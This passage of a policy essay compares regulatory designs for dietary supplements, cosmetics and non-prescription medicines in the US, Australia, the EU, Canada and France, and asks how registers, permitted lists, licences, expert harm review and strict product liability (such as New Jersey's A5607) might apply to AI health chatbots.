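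The Council for Responsible Nutrition has pushed for such a register for more than a decade. It argues that the FDA could concentrate on illegal products if it knew what was on the market. Durbin has also accommodated some of the industry's objections. According to NutraIngredients' *Sen. Durbin reintroduces Dietary Supplement Listing Act again* (2026), the new text no longer makes companies list every claim on their websites. This makes the register less useful, because a seller can keep the label mild and make bold claims online.

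Other trade groups oppose the bill, WholeFoods Magazine reported. The Natural Products Association calls it a "Trojan Horse" that would let the FDA act against lawful products on disputed legal grounds. The Alliance for Natural Health USA, a campaign group, fears that officials would use the list to pick out high-dose nutrients and strong herbs. The American Herbal Products Association accepts listing in principle but says nobody has explained how this bill would help against supplements that contain hidden drugs.

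The herbal association has a point, since a company that hides a drug in a capsule will also leave the drug out of the listing. But such a company would have to either give the FDA a name and address or sell an unlisted product, which officials could seize without first finding a drug in it. The bill would do least about a properly listed product that turns out to be harmful, because the FDA would still have to prove the danger.

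The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects the industry to face substantial costs. Companies would have to file and update a separate submission for each product, and the firm warns that a second failure to comply, even an accidental one, could lead to a felony conviction. A small company that often changes its products would find this harder than a large one with a legal department.

Similar bills failed in 2022 and 2024, according to Daily Intake (2026). Durbin is leaving the Senate. Neither current bill had moved past referral to a committee, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Stern (2026), in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*, expects disputes over mandatory listing in the new Congress.

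### What a register did for cosmetics

Congress has already tried a stronger version on cosmetics. Until 2022, companies did not have to register their factories, list their products or report serious injuries. The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act, passed in December of that year, requires all three. Companies must also keep records showing that their products are safe, and the FDA can order a recall if a company refuses to carry one out. The agency still doesn't approve cosmetics before sale, and no rule specifies which safety tests a company must run.

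The definition of serious harm is broader for cosmetics than for supplements. According to the FDA's *Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MoCRA)*, it includes infections, second-degree burns and significant hair loss, as well as deaths and hospital stays. Congress adapted the definition to the injuries that cosmetics tend to cause.

The early results are good but limited. The FDA now has more than a million product listings, up from 35,102 under the old voluntary scheme, according to Kozlowski in *How FDA is Implementing Landmark Cosmetics Legislation to Positively Impact Public Health*. Companies' reports of harm have more than tripled. Kozlowski is the FDA's chief scientist and has an interest in presenting the law as a success, but the agency can make these counts directly. They show that the FDA knows more than it did, though nobody has yet shown that fewer people are getting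 hurt.

The listings have already let the FDA measure how widely companies use PFAS, which it could not have done before. PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals, some of which companies add to make-up. The agency found intentionally added PFAS in 0.41% of products and then reviewed the safety of the 25 most common ones. The listings showed which products contained these chemicals, but the FDA had too little toxicity data to reach a conclusion about the safety of most of them.

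Progress has been slower on the parts of the law that need new rules. In spring 2026 Crowell & Moring was still telling clients to watch for the proposed rules on manufacturing and fragrance allergens.

A register for AI assistants could record the company, the model and its supplier, the health features, and a contact for reports of harm. Regulators might need one to find the many small apps built on other companies' models, though hardly to find ChatGPT. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes a blood pressure app from a Hong Kong company, with an estimated five million downloads, that offered a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor". When a tester reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and missed a possible blood clot in the lungs.

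Freyer and colleagues considered the app a medical device under existing law because it claimed a medical purpose, but it had no approval. They partly blamed app stores. If each health app needed a listing number, a store could automatically check for one before offering the app.

The cosmetics law exempts certain small businesses from listing, unless they make riskier products, such as injectables or products that touch the eye. Lawmakers could similarly exempt a small developer whose app suggests recipes, but not one whose app recommends doses. An exemption based on company size alone would be a mistake, because a tiny company can reach five million people.

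### Approved ingredients and a promise

Australia lets companies sell most supplements without a full evaluation, but limits their ingredients and health claims. These products, called "listed medicines", may contain only ingredients that the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has already assessed as low-risk, and their health claims must come from an approved list. The company certifies that it has followed the rules and holds evidence for its claims, and the product then goes on the national register.

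About 12,000 listed medicines are on the register. According to the TGA, officials choose some for review because of complaints, test results or reports of harm, and a computer picks others at random. The company must then provide what officials ask for, such as the label, the formula and the evidence behind its claims. If it doesn't answer in time, the TGA can cancel the listing, which makes the product illegal to sell. The review results go into a public database.

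The audits have found many failures. The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reported that 75% of products in a random sample in 2006 broke at least one requirement. Some of those breaches may have been minor label errors, so the figure doesn't show how many products were useless or unsafe. The auditors concluded that a country that makes it quick and cheap to enter the market needs effective checks afterwards.

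A more recent study by John McEwen of the TGA's published reviews suggests that those checks are rare. According to the Royal Australasian College of Physicians' *New study suggests only 2% of Listed Medicines added to the TGA* (2026), companies listed about 3,000 new products in 2022 and 2023, but only 62 of the reviews published for those years looked at whether the product worked. In 33 of these, the company lacked good evidence or had made claims that the rules don't allow. In May 2026 the TGA published a review of 21 magnesium products sold for exercise, 16 of which had too little evidence for their claims.

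The TGA picked these products because it suspected a problem, so a failure rate of 53% or 76% probably overstates how common weak evidence is. Random reviews would give a fairer figure. The TGA says it still carries them out, but McEwen found that it had published none since late 2018.

The number of audits matters because a company that cares only about money will gather evidence only when the loss from being caught without it is greater than the saving from not gathering it, divided by the chance that an auditor will ask for it. With a saving of $100,000 and a 2% chance of review, that loss would have to exceed $5 million. In practice a suspicious product is more likely to face a review, which lowers the figure. But an Australian company can ask the TGA to cancel its listing during a review, so the loss may be no more than the sales of one product.

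For AI assistants, the equivalent of an approved ingredient would be an approved task. A regulator might allow any company to offer explanations of common blood tests or reminders to take medicine if it certified that it had run a standard set of tests on its assistant. Calculating insulin doses would not be on the approved list and would need a full review. This approach is harder to apply to a general assistant, which can do both kinds of task in one conversation, than to a vitamin tablet, whose ingredients stay the same.

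AI health assistants would be easier to audit than supplements, because an official could ask an assistant thousands of questions without buying anything or sending samples to a laboratory. The company would have to give the official the version the public uses, and the questions would have to stay secret so that nobody could train a model on the answers.

### Approved recipes and approved sentences

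The United States uses a permitted list for many non-prescription medicines. Since 1972 the FDA has reviewed their active ingredients by category, such as antacids or cold remedies. The result is a monograph, which sets the ingredient, dose, uses and warnings. Any company that follows it can sell the medicine without seeking separate approval, because experts have already reviewed the evidence.

Monographs spare companies from repeating the same trials, but they can go out of date. One allowed companies to sell phenylephrine tablets as a decongestant, mainly on the basis of old studies. In September 2023 the FDA's advisers unanimously found that the recommended dose doesn't work when people swallow it, and in November 2024 the agency proposed removing oral phenylephrine from the monograph. By then people had been buying the tablets for decades. Congress had replaced the rulemaking process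 for monographs in 2020, partly so that the FDA could make such changes faster.

An AI monograph could supply approved answers to a few questions where a mistake is likely to be serious. For example, it might state the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, the warning signs of an overdose, and when to call an ambulance. A company that used the approved answer would have some legal protection. Approved answers would suit facts that are the same for nearly everyone, but they would work much less well for the man with aching legs and high cholesterol, because the right answer depends on his history.

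The European Union keeps a register of the health claims that sellers may make. For example, a company can tell customers that calcium "is needed for the maintenance of normal bones" if each serving contains enough calcium. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority assess the evidence for a claim before the Commission authorises it, and anyone may then use it. American sellers choose their own wording for such a claim and keep the evidence themselves.

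National governments submitted about 44,000 proposed claims, which officials merged into roughly 4,600. In 2012 the Commission authorised 222 of them. The scientists rejected many others because the evidence did not show that the food caused the benefit. Around 2,000 claims about plants have been on hold since then, largely because governments disagree about whether a long history of use should count as evidence. The register therefore applies a strict standard to vitamins and minerals but leaves claims for much of the herbal market undecided. It also does little about safety, since a supplement with no health claims doesn't need an entry.

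A similar register could control how companies promote AI assistants. A company might be allowed to advertise that its product "helps explain blood test results" only after passing a published test. In *Emerging shadow health systems*, van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026) propose a less rigid rule for Europe. Consumer law would treat a company as misleading consumers if it presented personalised health answers in a way that suggested clinical reliability without adequate validation. The rule would cover product design as well as advertisements, so a company could not avoid it by using vague wording.

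### A light licence in Canada

Canada reviews each supplement before sale, though much less thoroughly than a new drug. Since 2004 a company has had to apply to Health Canada, the federal health department, for a licence for each product, submitting its ingredients, doses, proposed claims and evidence. If the application matches one of the department's monographs, the review is short. A new ingredient or a stronger claim requires more evidence and a longer review. A licensed product carries an eight-digit number, and the companies that make, package, label or import it need a separate licence for their sites.

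The licence has not kept sellers honest after approval. In 2021 Canada's environment commissioner, who works within the Auditor General's office, examined 75 licensed products. More than half had misleading labels, and nearly nine in ten had misleading advertising. Health Canada had checked companies' applications, but it had no regular programme of factory inspections and did not check the products sold in shops often enough. It also could not order a recall of these products until 2023.

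By updating its model, an AI company could depart from its application much faster than a supplement maker could. A light licence would therefore have to specify which changes need a new review. It would also be easier to grant for one task than for a general assistant. Freyer and colleagues point out that a narrow purpose makes it easier to choose suitable benchmarks. They propose a middle ground in which makers state a clear purpose, restrict the software to it and test it for that purpose, with trials where needed.

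In Europe, van Kolfschooten and Petročnik would begin with assistants that process clinical-grade health data and give personal guidance. Regulators would presume that such a product has a medical purpose unless its maker proved otherwise. ChatGPT Health, which connects to medical records, would fall under that presumption if OpenAI launched it in Europe. But these products would then face ordinary device regulation, which is much more demanding than a Canadian supplement licence.

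Their other proposal is closer to a light licence. EU product safety law already covers digitally connected products, but no standards exist for health chatbots. The two researchers want standards that require good results on clinically relevant tests for any product that gives personal health guidance, whatever its maker calls it. The choice of tests would matter a great deal, because models' exam scores were a poor guide to their users' decisions in the British trial.

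### Expert investigation in France

France asks companies to notify the government before they sell a supplement, and it investigates reports of harm more systematically than most countries. A 2009 law assigned these investigations to the national food safety agency, ANSES. Doctors, pharmacists, companies and consumers can report cases. Medical experts then rate how likely the supplement is to have caused the illness, based on when the symptoms began, what else could explain them, and what earlier research has found.

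In March 2025 ANSES advised people not to take supplements containing *Garcinia cambogia*, a fruit sold for weight loss. The agency had received only a few dozen reports since 2009, but they included cases of severe hepatitis, and its experts had examined the cases in detail. The FDA's medical officers rarely have enough information to examine cases this closely.

The French scheme still depends on someone reporting an illness, so it also misses many cases. In a truly active system, investigators would search hospital records for unexplained liver failure and ask the patients what they had taken.

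In an AI version, an expert panel could review the transcript, the patient's medical records and the company's count of similar answers. The panel would judge separately whether the advice was wrong and whether it probably caused the harm.

### How lawsuits pressed supplement sellers

In the United States, injured customers can sue even when regulators do nothing. Lawsuits over ephedra affected the market before the FDA banned it. In 2002 Twinlab, a large supplement company, announced that it would stop selling ephedra, citing the rising cost of insurance. Insurers could respond to the growing number of claims without having to meet the legal test the FDA faced for a ban.

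But people who sue must show that the product injured them, which was as hard for them as for the FDA. Four people who had suffered strokes or a heart attack after taking Metabolife 356 won their case before an Alabama jury. In 2005 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict because it found their experts' evidence that the product caused the injuries unreliable. Metabolife filed for bankruptcy the same year, with many other claims pending. Lawsuits can put a company out of business and still leave some of its victims with little compensation.

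Lawyers also choose cases that they can prove cheaply, and it is much easier to prove that a label lacks a disclaimer on one panel than that a supplement damaged someone's liver. The Council for Responsible Nutrition's *Need to Know* (2026) describes many class actions over the disclaimer rule, which worried shops as well as manufacturers. These lawsuits gave companies a strong reason to check their disclaimers but little reason to run better clinical trials.

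### Chatbots as products

A bill in New Jersey would apply product liability law to AI chatbots. Normally, a person who sues for negligence must show that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, the person only has to show that a defective product caused the injury, however careful the company was. AI companies generally describe chatbots as services or tools, partly because strict liability applies mainly to products.

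Assembly Bill A5607 would class chatbots as consumer products and give their providers a duty to prevent them from injuring users. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and businesses that offer another company's chatbot. Providers could not present a chatbot's output as professional advice. Breaking the bill's specific requirements could cost $5,000 per violation, and users could sue for their losses and legal fees.

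The duty could be broader than ordinary strict liability, which requires a defect. A user who follows sound advice might still be hurt, for example by a rare reaction to a correctly chosen medicine. Courts would have to decide whether the provider owed that user anything.

Lawmakers introduced the bill on 5 October 2026. Two weeks later, a committee approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention, and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November. The bill follows a model bill by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America, which other states could copy. *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, from the federation, presents the model bill as a way to encourage safer technology without outlawing chatbots.

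One of the bill's privacy rules would generally stop companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years, which could work against injured users. If a chatbot dismissed a user's cancer, the user might not find out until more than two years later, and by then the company might have deleted the best evidence.

### The case against strict liability

AI companies can argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which courts have usually kept outside product liability. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice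 had a severe skin reaction.

This argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because a chatbot answers one person's question, can ask about their health first, and may encourage them over many conversations. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies allowed product liability claims about the app's design to continue, but distinguished that design from the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is harder to classify because it is both information and the result of how the company built and tested the model.

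Companies can also object that nobody has agreed what counts as a defect in a chatbot. An error rate of one in 1,000 would make a brake defective but may be excellent for a doctor. If companies were liable for every harmful answer, a company whose chatbot made errors less often than doctors could still face thousands of lawsuits.

The strongest objection to strict liability is that it would probably push companies to make their assistants refer too many people to doctors. A company whose assistant sends everyone to a doctor will rarely lose a lawsuit, because patients seldom sue over an unnecessary appointment. The researchers behind the Chinese hospital trial thought that legal risk had already made chatbots too ready to recommend tests. People who can't afford a doctor would lose the most, since the assistant would keep referring them to care they can't get.

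Small developers also object that, under A5607, they could be liable for the mistakes of a rented model that they can't inspect or retrain. They might pass the cost back to the supplier by contract, but a small customer has little power to demand this from OpenAI or Google. Insurance might cost more than they can afford.

Some proposals keep the threat of lawsuits but reward care. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent specified harmful conduct, with a defence for those that made reasonable efforts. Nationally, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a duty of care towards children. Companies would have to take precautions against foreseeable harm and show their care through safety tests with published results. A similar duty for health advice would give a company a reason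 to test its assistant, because good tests would help it in court, whereas under strict liability it would test to avoid injuries.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that applies strict liability to software, including AI, by treating it as a product. The directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But its preamble says that information is not a product, so a European court may have to decide whether a wrong dose from a chatbot is faulty software or bad information.

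Any kind of liability also depends on the defendant being able to pay. Character Technologies, like Metabolife, went bankrupt while facing claims over harm to its users. Lawmakers could require providers to carry insurance, which would protect victims but make it harder for small firms to enter the market.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares how the systems apply to supplements, cosmetics and medicines, and how New Jersey would apply strict liability to chatbots. The costs are rough judgments.

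| Design | Demanded before sale | Detected afterwards | Cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supplement register (proposed) | Product details and a copy of the label | Unlisted products | Low for each product, with legal risk for mistakes |
| US cosmetics law | Evidence of safety on file | Serious harm that customers report to the firm | Low to moderate; some firms exempt |
| Australian listing | Approved ingredients and claims; a promise that evidence exists | Missing evidence, if the regulator audits | Moderate |
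| US monographs | Compliance with the official recipe | Reported harm; outdated ingredients, slowly | Moderate for a listed ingredient, very high for a new one |
| EU claims register | An authorised claim, if the firm makes any | Unauthorised claims | Low for an existing claim, very high for a new one |
| Canadian licence | A short official review | Reported harm; misleading labels, if anyone checks | Moderate |
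| French reporting scheme | Notification | Reported harm, with an expert view of the cause | Low |
| Strict liability | Nothing | Injuries that someone traces to the product and sues over | Insurance; one large claim could close the firm |

Permitted lists help small firms with ordinary products most, because these firms can rely on evidence that others have paid for. A small AI developer could benefit in the same way if its supplier had already tested the model on health questions and shared the results, as the FDA suggested with its master files. The developer would still have to test its own app, since different instructions can change the model's answers.

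A register or a French-style panel would cost small firms little, but neither would stop a bad assistant from launching. A Canadian-style licence might stop one, but it would also delay good ones. Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for vitamins. If a review took seven months, the company might have replaced the model before the regulator finished.
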